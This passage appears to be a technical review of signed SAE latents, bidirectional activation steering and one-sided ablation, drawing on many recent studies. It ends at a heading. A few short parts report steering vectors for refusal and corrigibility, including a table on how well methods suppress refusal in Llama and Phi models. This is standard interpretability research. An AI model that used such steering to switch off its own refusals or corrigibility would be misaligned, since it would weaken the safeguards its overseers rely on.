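The audit measures the rate of opposition better than its difference from chance. None of the 30 random pairings were opposites, but their true rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the audit can't show whether opposites are more common among signed latents than among random pairings. The comparison of unrelated packing is also imprecise. The reported interval for the latents is 50% to 79%, and there were only 30 random pairings, so the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The audit could therefore have missed a modest tendency for the two sides to share a subject.

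### Whether the judges were good enough

The obvious objection is that the judges may have missed opposites that were there. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge used "unrelated packing" for 64% of items and the other three labels for 12% each, chance agreement would be about 45%. A kappa of 0.50 would then mean that the judges gave the same label to about 73% of items, which is lower than the 90% implied by 135 consensus items out of 150. Either the judges agreed more often on the latents than on the controls, or "consensus", which the description of the audit doesn't define, covers more than identical labels.

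Both judges labelled all four clear calibration opposites correctly, which shows that they understood the task. But four items are too few to establish a high success rate, since a judge who recognised only half of all opposites would still get all four right about one time in 16. If the judges did miss half, the estimate would rise from 1.5% to about 3% and the top of the interval to about 9%, so opposites would still be rare. Real latents are messier than the calibration items, so the judges may have missed a larger share of the opposites among them.

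The ceiling items, which paired two sets of passages from the same side of a single latent, give a better idea of how noisy the comparisons are. The judges saw a relation between the two sets in 9 of 12 items (75%). In the other three, they may have missed a relation, or the side may not have had one consistent meaning.

Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the latents, or about 54. Two of these had opposite sides, so opposition was rare (about 4%) even where the judges could make some sense of the texts.

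The 36% also affects how to read the 64% for unrelated packing. The judges gave that label to about 86 latents. At most 52 of those can have had two partly interpretable sides, so at least 34 had a side that at least one judge couldn't interpret. For those latents, the judges saw no relation between the sides, but they didn't necessarily identify two distinct concepts. The audit is good evidence that recognisable opposites aren't widespread, but weaker evidence that most latents hold two clean, unrelated features.

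Human readers might judge the same passages better than the two models did, but more information might help more. The judges saw only the texts that activate each side, and some latents may make more sense with a list of the tokens that each side makes more likely. Such a list would need its own random control, because any direction makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

### The exception, latent 14393

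Latent 14393, the noun latent described earlier, is one of the two whose sides the judges called opposites. Wieciech and colleagues consider it a genuine axis because both judges independently contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones.

Matching descriptions are stronger evidence than matching labels. Two judges could both choose "opposition" by luck, but they are unlikely to describe the same unusual grammatical contrast unless something in the passages led them to it. Few researchers would have thought to look for this contrast, unlike the one between man and woman. However, both judges read the same 24 passages, and language models trained on similar data may share habits of description.

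A simple follow-up would be to record the latent's sign on new sentences with concrete and abstract nouns, each in singular and plural form. This would show which property matters, since "concrete and countable" and "abstract and plural" differ in more than one way. If the sign followed concreteness for both singular and plural nouns, the latent would be a good example of semantic opposition.

### How the paper's claims changed

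The first version of the paper presented two-sided latents largely as a way to represent opposed concepts. It called latent 22641 "the paper's motivating case" and said it carried anticorrelated evidence about the real world along one direction. It also used the share of latents active on both sides as a lower bound on how many features come in anticorrelated pairs. It acknowledged among its limitations that the evaluation covered reconstruction and capacity but included no causal interventions.

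The later version adds the audit and the interventions, and withdraws the claim that a latent's two sides have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues now limit their claims to the SAE's capacity, how few of its latents are dead, and the causal effects of its latents. They describe "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as a conceptual motivation, and say that the share of latents active on both sides measures how much capacity is used, not whether the two sides have opposite meanings. They also add the warning about the showcase latents mentioned earlier.

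The revision is incomplete. The passage after that warning still calls latent 22641 the motivating case and says the examples match the paper's theoretical picture, so a reader who goes straight to the examples could come away with the original claim. The judges also never tested 22641, the paper's best-known example, because the audit sampled from SAEs with 16,384 latents and 22641 belongs to an SAE with 32,768.

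The audit is more credible because Wieciech and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and published a result that went against their motivating idea. They say they should have expected the result, since training pairs features by their statistics, not their meaning. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the data. It may also be incomplete, because Fel and colleagues found that in DINOv2, how often two latents were active together explained only about 8% of the variation in how similar their directions were.

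### Small models and opposites without names

Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B are small, and the audit can't rule out that larger models represent more abstract concepts more cleanly. But size alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with DINOv2, whose activations in the study by Fel and colleagues had only 768 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the two language models. The contrast could come from the difference between text and images, or from Fel and colleagues picking out their pairs and knowing which latents belonged together. A blinded reading of the DINOv2 pairs, mixed with random pairs of latents, would help separate these explanations.

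A harder objection is that a model may use oppositions that people have no name for. For example, the uncertainty pair that Sun and colleagues found tracks how sure the model is about the next token. A judge who saw only text might describe the two sides as unrelated sets of words. The audit's labels would then reflect the judge's failure to find the right concept.

The audit can miss opposites that people can't express, so Wieciech and colleagues limit their conclusion to opposition that judges can name. But this limit shouldn't count as evidence for hidden opposites. Anyone could claim that the model treats any two features on a line as opposites in some way that people can't express. To be testable, the claim has to predict something, such as the sign that the latent will take in new texts.

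One could also test for a relation between the two sides without asking judges to name it. A judge would read passages from one side of a latent, then choose which of two other sets came from the same latent. The wrong set would come from another latent at the same site. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time, so with 150 latents, a success rate above about 58% would be hard to attribute to chance. The test would detect any recognisable relation, including a shared subject, but judges would have to answer further questions to show whether the relation was opposition.

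### Opposite effects in the same latents

The audit and the intervention experiment used the same sample of latents, except for four that have no intervention results. The judges rarely found that a latent's two sides had opposite meanings, yet the average SCS was 0.83. These results would conflict only if opposite effects required opposite meanings.

The two latents that the judges called opposites don't account for the high average score. Even if both had scored 1, the other 144 would still average 0.83. The latents whose sides the judges found related can't account for it alone either. If every latent outside the unrelated group had the maximum score of 1, the 86 or so that the judges called unrelated would still have to average about 0.71 to bring the overall mean to 0.83, and more if any of the others scored below 1.

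The passages show what text leads earlier layers to put an activation on one side or the other, while the intervention shows how later layers respond when that activation moves. In the semicolon example, the earlier layers would produce the pairing, and the roughly linear response of the later layers would produce the opposite effects.

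## Steering behaviour in both directions

The SCS concerns a single next-token prediction, but people usually steer a model to change whole responses. Some studies that steered both ways and judged the resulting text found clean reversals. For example, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a roughly symmetric reversal with negative multipliers. Other studies found that the two signs had unequal or unrelated effects. To interpret either result, we need to know how the researchers built the direction, how much room the behaviour had to change, and whether the steered text still made sense.

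### Narrative latents that bring out the Assistant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that separate a chatbot's default voice, which they call the Assistant, from the characters it plays or writes about. They studied Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 34-layer open model trained to follow instructions, using non-negative SAEs with about 65,000 latents each at layers 9, 17 and 22. Across 42,500 emotionally charged samples, the model answered as the Assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog), or wrote a story.

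They selected latents that were often active where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins, or on the words "you" and "I", and that were more active in some settings than in others. They then steered with each latent by changing the activation at every token to

x′ = x + 2md  or  x′ = x − 2md

where d is the latent's direction and m is the highest value the latent reached in the data.

The test used 12 prompts: four about the Assistant's identity, four that assign a character and four that ask for a story. For each prompt and each sign, the researchers generated three responses, one by always taking the most likely token and two by random sampling. This gave 72 steered responses per latent, which they compared with 36 unsteered ones. The steered responses formed six groups of 12, one for each combination of prompt type and sign. A language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, described the most coherent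 change in each group and listed the responses that showed it. A latent passed if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 responses showed the change.

In total, 529 latents passed. The researchers read the judge's descriptions and sorted the latents by effect. They classed 92 as narrative (making the text more vivid and literary) and 15 as Assistant-inducing.

To check the judge, a person labelled 191 responses from 25 latents as showing or not showing the effect. The judge had detected the effect in 98% of the responses where the person saw it, and the person agreed with about 90% of the judge's positive labels. A second person agreed with the first on 93% of responses. This is good evidence that the judge labelled individual responses reliably, but the labelling used the judge's descriptions of the effects, so it doesn't show that people would have described them the same way.

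When the researchers steered negatively with 11 of the 92 narrative latents, the writing became plainer and the Assistant appeared. The model discussed how it would play a character instead of playing the character, or gave characters the Assistant's mannerisms. Steering negatively with four of the 15 Assistant-inducing latents had narrative effects. No other pair of classes was related in this way.

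Latent 133 in layer 9 is one of the clearest examples. It was active in every story and in nearly all samples for three of the characters, compared with 45% for the teacher, whose style is closest to the Assistant's, and only 4.3% for the Assistant. Positive steering added poetic devices and depth of character, while negative steering restored the Assistant's way of speaking, often starting with its usual preamble.

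Danilov and colleagues also steered along 150 random directions of similar strength. Of these, 86 passed the same test for a consistent effect, so strong steering often produces something a judge can describe. None of the 86 brought out the Assistant. This is reassuring but not conclusive for the link between narrative and Assistant effects, because the 11 narrative latents are only 2% of the 529. If random directions had the same effect at that rate, the chance of finding none among 86 would still be 16%.

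A second experiment used much smaller doses, a quarter and a half of the average peak. The researchers measured how far apart positive and negative steering moved the activations along an axis from the Assistant to the characters, then subtracted the separation expected from the direction's angle to that axis. For all 11 latents, positive steering moved the activations closer to the characters than negative steering did. Each latent's largest separation at any layer was 1.0 to 3.7 times the spread among random latents.

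The link between narrative and Assistant behaviour therefore doesn't depend on extreme doses. But 1.0 is modest for the best of many layers. The separation also measures only the difference between the effects of the two pushes, which is the odd part of the response, so it could be large even if only one push had an effect.

### What a negative dose means for a latent that is never negative

The value of a non-negative latent lies between 0 and its peak m, so subtracting 2md leaves a contribution between −2md and −md. The negative dose therefore does more than remove the latent, even at its peak, and where the latent is inactive, the whole push goes past zero. The positive dose raises the contribution to between 2md and 3md, which is also outside the normal range. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that such steering creates unusual internal states, so they interpret only the direction and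 consistency of its effects, not how the effects depend on dose.

The latent never takes negative values, so the SAE doesn't indicate what its negative side should mean. The simplest explanation for the Assistant's appearance is that it is the default voice of a model trained to be an assistant. Steering away from immersion in a story would then bring that voice back, much as a model steered away from French may fall back on English. On this account, the narrative latent is one-sided, and its negative side doesn't represent the Assistant.

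Alternatively, the model may represent the Assistant in roughly the opposite direction, in which case a negative push adds a real Assistant feature. The activity of the 11 latents doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. Nine had less than 1% of their average activation in the Assistant setting, but latents whose activations can't be negative would be inactive there in either case. The cosine similarities between the narrative and Assistant-inducing latents would be more informative.

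Ordinary Assistant prompts would also be a good test, because the narrative latents are usually already inactive there. A moderate negative push should change little if the Assistant is only a fallback, but should exaggerate the Assistant's habits if an Assistant feature occupies the other side. Smaller pushes would help too, because if the Assistant has already returned by the time the latent reaches zero, its return can be explained without any effect beyond zero.

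Some conversations come close to this last case. Latent 133 was active in 23% of the Assistant samples that involved stress. In emotional conversations like these, the Assistant sometimes became theatrical and wrote stage directions, and negative steering moved it back towards its default manner. This result is easier to interpret than steering from zero activation, because the steering at least began by removing activation the model had produced itself.

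### How the choice of contrast fixes the negative side

Many steering studies use no SAE. They make a difference vector by averaging the model's activations on two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. An early example for GPT-2 XL subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks each activation into a feature and a centre, where the centre is the average over many texts:

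(love + centre) − (hate + centre) = love − hate

Adding this vector makes the output more loving and less hateful, and subtracting it does the opposite. This reversal results from how the experimenter constructed the vector, so it would occur even if the model represented love and hate in two unrelated directions.

The same post describes steering GPT-2 Small with a vector for fantasy minus sports. Adding the vector turned a story about a boy kicking a football into one about a magical creature by a lake. Subtracting it should make the text more about sports, even though fantasy and sports are not opposites. The two sides of a difference vector can thus correspond to recognisable concepts simply because someone chose those concepts.

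One can instead subtract only the centre, which leaves just the love feature. Subtracting the resulting vector from the model's activations then reduces love, and if hate appears in the output, the experimenter didn't build it into the vector. A centred vector is therefore a fairer test of what lies opposite a concept in the model, even if a love-minus-hate vector steers better.

Using uncentred activations can also be misleading. ojorgensen took the average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL and looked up the tokens that each average pointed to most strongly. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and "warrior".

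A similar problem affects comparisons between emotions. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found no pair of opposite emotions whose vectors had a negative cosine. In SmolLM2, the cosine between happy and sad was 0.32, which is low compared with the model's random baseline of about 0.81. The positive value therefore does not rule out an axis from happy to sad, and the paper warns against reading the missing negative values as a lack of structure.

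*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares vectors built from opposing contrasts with vectors built from neutral ones. For sentiment, an opposing contrast pairs "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", and a neutral contrast pairs the same sentence with "This film lasts two hours". The researchers built both kinds of vector for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five open models. They then steered the models with vectors of equal length and measured the result with a classifier they had trained to tell the two poles apart.

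| Vector added | Change in evidence for the positive pole, on positive texts | Change in evidence for the opposite pole, on opposite texts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus opposite | +0.294 | −0.294 |
| Positive minus neutral | +0.055 | −0.055 |

The symmetry within each row is exact because the classifier is linear, so it is not a finding about the models. A fixed steering shift changes the classifier's score by the same amount on every text, which means evidence for one pole must rise by as much as evidence for the other falls.

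Pushing along the opposing contrast moved the score about five times as far as pushing along the neutral contrast. Most of the neutral contrast must therefore point in some other direction, probably towards whatever distinguishes an opinion from a plain statement of fact. If so, subtracting it would do more to make a text less opinionated than to make it negative.

These are changes in activations, and the same researchers found that they often didn't produce the intended change in the text. When a blinded judge compared steered responses with unsteered ones, those steered by adding a fixed difference vector expressed the target pole more strongly in only 13% of cases, counting ties as failures. Prompting the model to express the target more strongly succeeded in 74%.

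Their preferred method, the conceptor, is a filter fitted to the activations of both sets of texts, and it succeeded in about half the cases. In the classifier experiment, they used it to amplify each text's deviation from the midpoint between the sets, so it pushed positive and negative texts in different directions. Conceptors fitted to opposing texts strengthened both poles in all 30 conditions, while those fitted to a neutral contrast did so in 7. The choice of contrast therefore affects the result even when the experimenter doesn't choose the sign of the push.

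### Directions that detect a concept one way and promote it the other

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that point towards texts containing a concept but suppress the concept when added, the opposite of what one would expect. They call these inverted steering vectors.

They worked with single attention heads. For each head, they calculated the difference vector μ between texts with and without a concept, and scored a text by multiplying the head's output r by this vector (r · μ). A vector counts as inverted if it meets three conditions:

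- It detects the concept well. In most of their tests, a text with the concept had to outscore a text without it at least 85% of the time.
- The best result from subtracting the vector is well above the worst result from adding it, where the result is how strongly the concept appears in the model's answers.
- The concept tends to weaken steadily as the dose rises from negative to positive, with a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower.

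The second and third conditions apply only to doses at which the model still answers properly. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had a detection score of 97%, but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell with each increase in dose.

An inverted vector has the reverse of its intended effect on average across prompts, so changing its sign makes it useful. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* counts something different, the individual samples on which an otherwise normal vector works backwards.

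The definition doesn't require the two signs to have equal effects. Suppose five negative doses raise the concept by successively larger amounts and five positive doses do nothing. The rank correlation is still about −0.92, so the vector could qualify even though only its negative side has an effect.

Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors for all five concepts they tested (corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness) in each of three models. They report 45 such vectors because they selected the three strongest for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, so the total doesn't show how common these vectors are.

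A practical test suggests that the problem affects more than a few heads. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a common steering method, picks the heads that best detect a concept and steers them all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues flipped the sign for heads they predicted were inverted, which improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments. In Gemma 3 12B, steering towards truthfulness with the standard method left the rate of truthful answers at 71%, while the corrected version raised it to 82%. These gains depend on predicted signs, though, and don't show what share of heads is actually inverted.

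The prediction comes from the effect on later heads. Adding αμ to a head's output always raises that head's own score, since

(r + αμ) · μ = r · μ + α|μ|²

where |μ| is the length of μ. For a positive α, the head's output therefore looks as if the concept were more strongly present. With a normal vector, later heads that detect the concept also tend to score higher. With an inverted vector, they tend to score lower, as if the concept were absent. The average response of the later heads identified the type of vector correctly in 81% of 90 cases, before the model had generated any text.

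Torop and colleagues treat this as a correlate of inversion, not its cause. It shows that the reversal happens inside the network, before the model writes its answer, but it doesn't explain why later heads respond that way. Some heads may detect a concept so that later layers can counteract it, in which case a stronger signal would increase suppression. Nobody seems to have tested this for these vectors.

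If a vector is inverted, labels chosen by reading texts predict the wrong effect for each push. The two pushes still have opposite effects, and the two sets of texts may even have opposite meanings. The SCS can't detect the error because it doesn't use labels.

Detection may also be a poor predictor of steering strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well the vector steered.

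### Training a direction to work both ways

If a direction doesn't reliably steer both ways, one can train it to. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, do this with a method called Concept DAS. It replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + (a − w · h)w

If w has length one, this sets the activation's position along w to a and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged.

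Training uses pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without. The model runs on the prompt without the concept, but with its position along w taken from the other prompt. Training adjusts w so that the model's next-token probabilities match those it would normally give for the prompt with the concept. A second term in the objective does the same with the prompts swapped, and training minimises the sum of the two terms. Because each position comes from a real prompt, it is less likely to take the model outside its normal range than a multiple of w chosen by hand.

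The researchers compared Concept DAS with ordinary difference vectors on refusal. A higher score is better in every column.

| Model | Concept DAS, inducing refusal | Concept DAS, suppressing refusal | Difference vector, inducing refusal | Difference vector, suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100 | 30 | 98 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 91 | 99 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 84 | 83 | 6 |

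The difference vectors were good at inducing refusal but poor at suppressing it. Concept DAS did both well in the two Llama models, so the weakness probably came from the difference vectors or how they were applied, rather than from a general resistance to suppression. In Phi-3.5-mini, suppression remained weak despite training for both directions.

RePS, a method that trains on preferences between responses, suppressed refusal better than Concept DAS in Phi-3.5-mini, with a score of 84. But suppressing refusal with RePS in Llama-3.1-8B cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by about 36 points, while Concept DAS left it almost unchanged. On AxBench, a broader steering benchmark, Concept DAS outperformed RePS in two of four settings.

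When the training objective rewards opposite effects along a direction, those effects are weak evidence about how the model normally organises a concept. They do show that a single direction can move behaviour both ways.

### Ceilings and floors

Steering in opposite directions can have unequal effects just because a behaviour is already near its limit. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) gives an example using drawings that look like either a duck or a rabbit. Without steering, a vision-language model described them as ducks 91.7% of the time. Steering towards "duck" had no effect, while steering towards "rabbit" produced rabbit captions for 33.3% of the drawings, with little loss of fluency.

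These results are compatible with equally strong pushes in opposite directions, if strength is measured by the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "duck" and the probability of anything else. If a third of the captions mention rabbits, at most two-thirds can still be for ducks, so the rabbit push lowered the log-odds of "duck" by at least 1.7. An equal push toward "duck" would raise its probability from 91.7% to at least 98.4%. That is a rise of only about 7 percentage points, compared with a fall of 25 for the rabbit push, and would be hard to see in a small set of images.

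In the same study's drawings with a hidden face, steering towards one reading raised its rate from 30% to 60%, but steering towards the other left its rate at 50%. A ceiling is a poor explanation because the second reading had plenty of room to increase. This may therefore be a true asymmetry, though it comes from a small number of drawings. For drawings that can be seen as a young or an old woman, steering in either direction did not produce a caption that specified one reading, although the captions did change in other ways.

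Log-odds also help when the unsteered rate is near zero and has little room to fall. *Representation Without Control* (2026) steered a Gemma model along a direction meant to separate realised gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. The model classified 14.0% of cases as realised without steering, 19.8% at a dose of +100 and 12.0% at −100. In percentage points, the positive push had 2.9 times the effect of the negative one. In log-odds, the changes were +0.42 and −0.18, a ratio of 2.3, so the low starting rate explains only part of the difference. Both effects were small, accuracy stayed near chance, and the paper notes that a duplicated instruction in its prompts may have affected these results.

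The simplest precaution is to start from prompts on which the model shows the behaviour about half the time. If there are no such prompts, the experimenter can compare log-odds, or measure the model's preference between two answers before it generates one.

### Damaged text

Steering can also seem to work because it has damaged the text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated text from a model steered towards joy or anger. Their ratings of how positive the text was differed by more than six points on a ten-point scale between the two emotions. Coherence averaged 8.45 for joy but only 2.43 for anger, where the text was extremely profane and often broken. Ratings of emotion alone would have looked like a clear reversal, without showing that steering towards anger had largely broken the model's output. The study used directions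 derived from probes and doesn't establish that joy and anger were two signs of one vector.

Automatic checks can miss damage too. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered between obeying a system instruction and obeying a conflicting request from the user. In one example, strong positive steering made the model write distorted sentences in the future tense. The checker was meant to tell present tense from past, but it only tested for the absence of past-tense forms, so it accepted them. In another, strong negative steering made the model follow the user's request for JSON, a structured data format, more emphatically, by writing a nested object instead of the single entry it had written before. Both outputs counted as successes under the automatic check, but only the second showed the intended effect.

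In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a test that can distinguish the effects of steering in a particular direction from general damage to the output. Their SAE selects, for each token, the layer that matters most to the model's prediction. They trained it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found some latents that were more active on helpful responses and others that were more active on harmful ones. They then amplified and suppressed both kinds, and asked GPT-4o whether the steered response was better than the original. Steered responses should win more than half the comparisons when helpful latents are amplified or harmful ones are suppressed, and less than half when the reverse is done.

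A steering method that only damaged the text would lose in all four conditions, so it would appear to pass the two where losing is expected. To separate damage from steering, the last columns of the table give the average shift in the expected direction and the average shift regardless of direction, both in percentage points from 50%.

| SAE | Amplify helpful | Suppress helpful | Amplify harmful | Suppress harmful | Shift in expected direction | Overall shift |
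|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 62.5% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 62.9% | +13.7 | −1.0 |
| RouteSAE | 46% | 50% | 36% | 50% | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| TopK | 26% | 34% | 50% | 40% | −4.5 | −12.5 |
| Gated | 44% | 38% | 52% | 40% | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| ReLU | 38% | 50% | 38% | 46% | −1.0 | −7.0 |

ScopeSAE's latents changed the responses in the expected direction with almost no overall loss of quality. The TopK latents mostly made responses worse whichever way the researchers steered. The other SAEs' win rates are all even whole numbers, which is consistent with 50 comparisons per condition. If so, the margin of error for the shift in the expected direction would be about 7 points, and only ScopeSAE's shift would be clearly different from zero.

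This test shows that suppressing a latent can have roughly the opposite effect to amplifying it, at least on a broad judgement of quality. It doesn't show that helpfulness and harmfulness are two sides of one direction, because it covers two separate sets of latents.

### Asymmetries that remain

Ceilings and damaged text don't obviously explain some unequal effects. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) built one direction from good news and a separate one from negative examples, then added each to 50 neutral prompts. The good-news direction made the output steadily more positive as the dose rose. The negative direction had a strongly inverted effect in a small Llama model and a weaker, flatter one in Qwen models. A direction built from negative examples therefore needn't behave like the reverse of one built from positive examples. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because the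 study's measure of positivity depends partly on the reference words it uses.

Side effects can be asymmetric as well. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that steering Gemma-2-2B-it slightly toward some concepts raised its MMLU score. Reversing the sign eliminated some of these gains and turned others into losses. Where a gain became a loss, the two signs had opposite effects. This suggests that the direction overlaps with something the model uses to answer the questions, but it doesn't imply that the concept's opposite is ignorance of the exam's subjects.

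Clean reversals do occur in better-controlled experiments. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added emotion vectors derived from images to the activations of three vision-language models. Positive doses raised the probability of the matching emotion and on average lowered that of five others, while negative doses did the reverse. Smaller doses had smaller effects with the same signs. The controls were random vectors of equal length and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors. Measuring the other five emotions also helps show what a negative dose does. If subtracting a happiness vector raises all five about equally, it has mainly removed happiness. If it raises sadness far more than the rest, that is better evidence for an axis between happiness and sadness.

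## Ablating one side at a time

Ablation removes only what a latent already contributes, whereas steering can push a model into states it would never reach on its own. If the latent is signed, one can remove only its positive values or only its negative values. Comparing the damage from each ablation helps show whether the model relies on both sides, but is less useful for showing whether their effects are opposite. A brief search found no published one-sided ablations of signed SAE latents, so the closest evidence comes from neurons and from studies that removed a whole direction.

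### Removing the positive or the negative values

Let a be the latent's value and d its direction. To remove only the positive side, subtract the latent's contribution wherever a is above zero:

x′ = x − max(0, a)d

To remove only the negative side, subtract it wherever a is below zero:

x′ = x − min(0, a)d

| Latent's value | Shift when removing the positive side | Shift when removing the negative side |
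|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5d | none |
| 0 | none | none |
| −3 | none | +3d |

The two ablations push the activation in opposite directions by construction, so opposite effects on the output are again no evidence that the two sides have opposite meanings. Comparing which predictions each ablation worsens, and by how much, is more informative.

Ablating both sides and averaging the results can hide the effect of each side. Suppose the latent is +5 on half of its active tokens and −3 on the other half, and each unit of activation raises some output token's logit by 0.2. Removing the positive side lowers that logit by 1.0 and removing the negative side raises it by 0.6, but averaged over all active tokens, the logit falls by only 0.2.

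*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* splits the average effect of zeroing a latent into two parts. The first is the latent's mean value times the output's mean sensitivity to it, and the second depends on how the latent's value and that sensitivity vary together. If a signed latent's positive and negative values average to zero, the first part is zero even if both sides matter. Measuring the model's loss avoids most of this cancellation, because removing useful information from either side tends to raise the loss. But a loss averaged over both sides doesn't show which side was useful.

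Projecting out the whole direction is a blunter edit:

x′ = x − (d · x)d

Projecting out d removes everything along d, including contributions from other latents whose directions overlap with it. It also removes positive and negative components alike, so an effect pooled over both can't be attributed to either side. One could apply the projection only where d · x is positive, but then the result depends on the choice of zero point.

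### What each account predicts

The three accounts of what a direction contains make different predictions about which texts each ablation should damage.

| Account | Removing the positive side | Removing the negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites, such as hot and cold | Worse predictions in texts about heat | Worse predictions in texts about cold |
| Unrelated packing, such as cities and semicolons | Worse predictions of city names | Worse predictions of punctuation |
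| One-sided feature on the positive side | Worse predictions where the feature is present | Little or no change |

A one-sided feature should be the easiest to recognise. Its unused side often has hardly any values to remove, so the ablation only confirms what the latent's activity already showed. Ablation is more informative when a latent often takes negative values that the model doesn't need. This could happen because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, including variation that later layers ignore. Removing those negative values would not change the model's output, although steering to a negative value still might.

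Telling whether the two sides represent opposites or unrelated concepts is harder, because the lists of affected tokens can look opposite in either case. A better test is a task that depends on both sides. If the latent represents temperature, a model choosing between "hot" and "cold" should make more mistakes on hot items when the positive side is ablated and on cold items when the negative side is ablated. If one side represents cities and the other semicolons, ablating each side should impair its own task and leave the other intact. But the experimenter has to guess the relevant concepts in advance, and two sides that seem to serve separate tasks may share one that nobody tested.

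### What the model uses and what it can be made to do

Ablation sets a latent to zero, a value it already has on most tokens, and never flips its sign. If removing a value of −3 makes the model's prediction worse, the model was using that value in that text. Setting the latent to −3 in a text where it was +5 instead tests how later layers respond to a value the text didn't produce, and the model may never respond that way without intervention.

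Another advantage of ablation is practical: it has no strength to tune, whereas the results of a steering experiment can depend heavily on the strength chosen. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, uses ablation for this reason.

However, zero is an ordinary value only for the latent on its own. If the heat latent is set to zero on a text about a heatwave while every related latent stays active, the combination may be as unusual as anything steering produces. Damage from an ablation can therefore include general disruption, and the experiment needs controls for that.

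Wieciech and colleagues list ablations of individual features among the tests they left for later. They could run these with little change to their procedure by adding a dose of zero and grouping the texts by the sign the latent already has in each one.

### Removing the negative values of neurons

One-sided ablation exists for neurons, the units of an MLP. Each neuron computes a number called a pre-activation and passes it through an activation function. Older networks often used ReLU, but most current language models use smoother functions that let some of the negative signal through. SiLU, for example, turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03. Researchers have often treated a neuron as inactive when its pre-activation is negative.

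Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested the effect of removing only the negative pre-activations of what they call Wasserstein neurons. These are the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a bell-shaped distribution. They replaced each of these neurons' pre-activations a with max(a, 0), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

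One control made the same edit to an equal number of random neurons. The other made it to the 20% to 50% of neurons closest to a bell curve. This was enough to raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about as much as the main ablation did. The grammar test used about 350,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

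| Model | Unedited | Wasserstein neurons | Random neurons | Control with matched perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

Two of the models fell almost to chance. The losses were much smaller on BLiMP, which tests more kinds of grammar, where scores fell by 2 to 5 points. In Llama, the ablation also lowered scores on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension by about 4 points on average, but the matched control lowered them by about 11. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the loss in grammar. The evidence for this is weaker in Qwen, where the main ablation did more harm than the control on both kinds of test.

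Kong and colleagues also removed the positive values of Wasserstein neurons, which raised perplexity more than removing the negative ones. So the models use both sides, and the positive side probably carries more of the information. But they measured only perplexity in this comparison, so we don't know whether the positive values are also used for grammar and can't yet compare the roles of the two sides.

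Reversing the sign of the negative outputs did even more damage. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. The researchers conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. This is plausible, but reversing a value changes it twice as much as setting it to zero, since −0.27 becomes +0.27 instead of 0. Some of the extra damage may come from this larger change.

These results don't transfer directly to signed latents. In the three models in the table, a second number multiplies each neuron's output before it is added to the residual stream. If that number is negative, a negative pre-activation pushes the residual stream the same way as a positive one would with a positive multiplier. So the sign of a pre-activation doesn't determine which side of a direction the neuron pushes toward, whereas the sign of a latent does.

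A single side can also contain more than one category. Kong and colleagues examined a neuron in Pythia 1.4B that separates "for" from "the" by giving one a more negative value than the other. In eight of the ten pairs it separated most strongly, both tokens had negative values. Setting those values to zero erases the distinction. As the researchers point out, the ablation is bound to affect such pairs more than pairs with a positive member, so the link they found between how common these pairs are in a layer and how much the ablation worsens the model's grammar may partly reflect the method.

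### Plus and minus signs in mathematics

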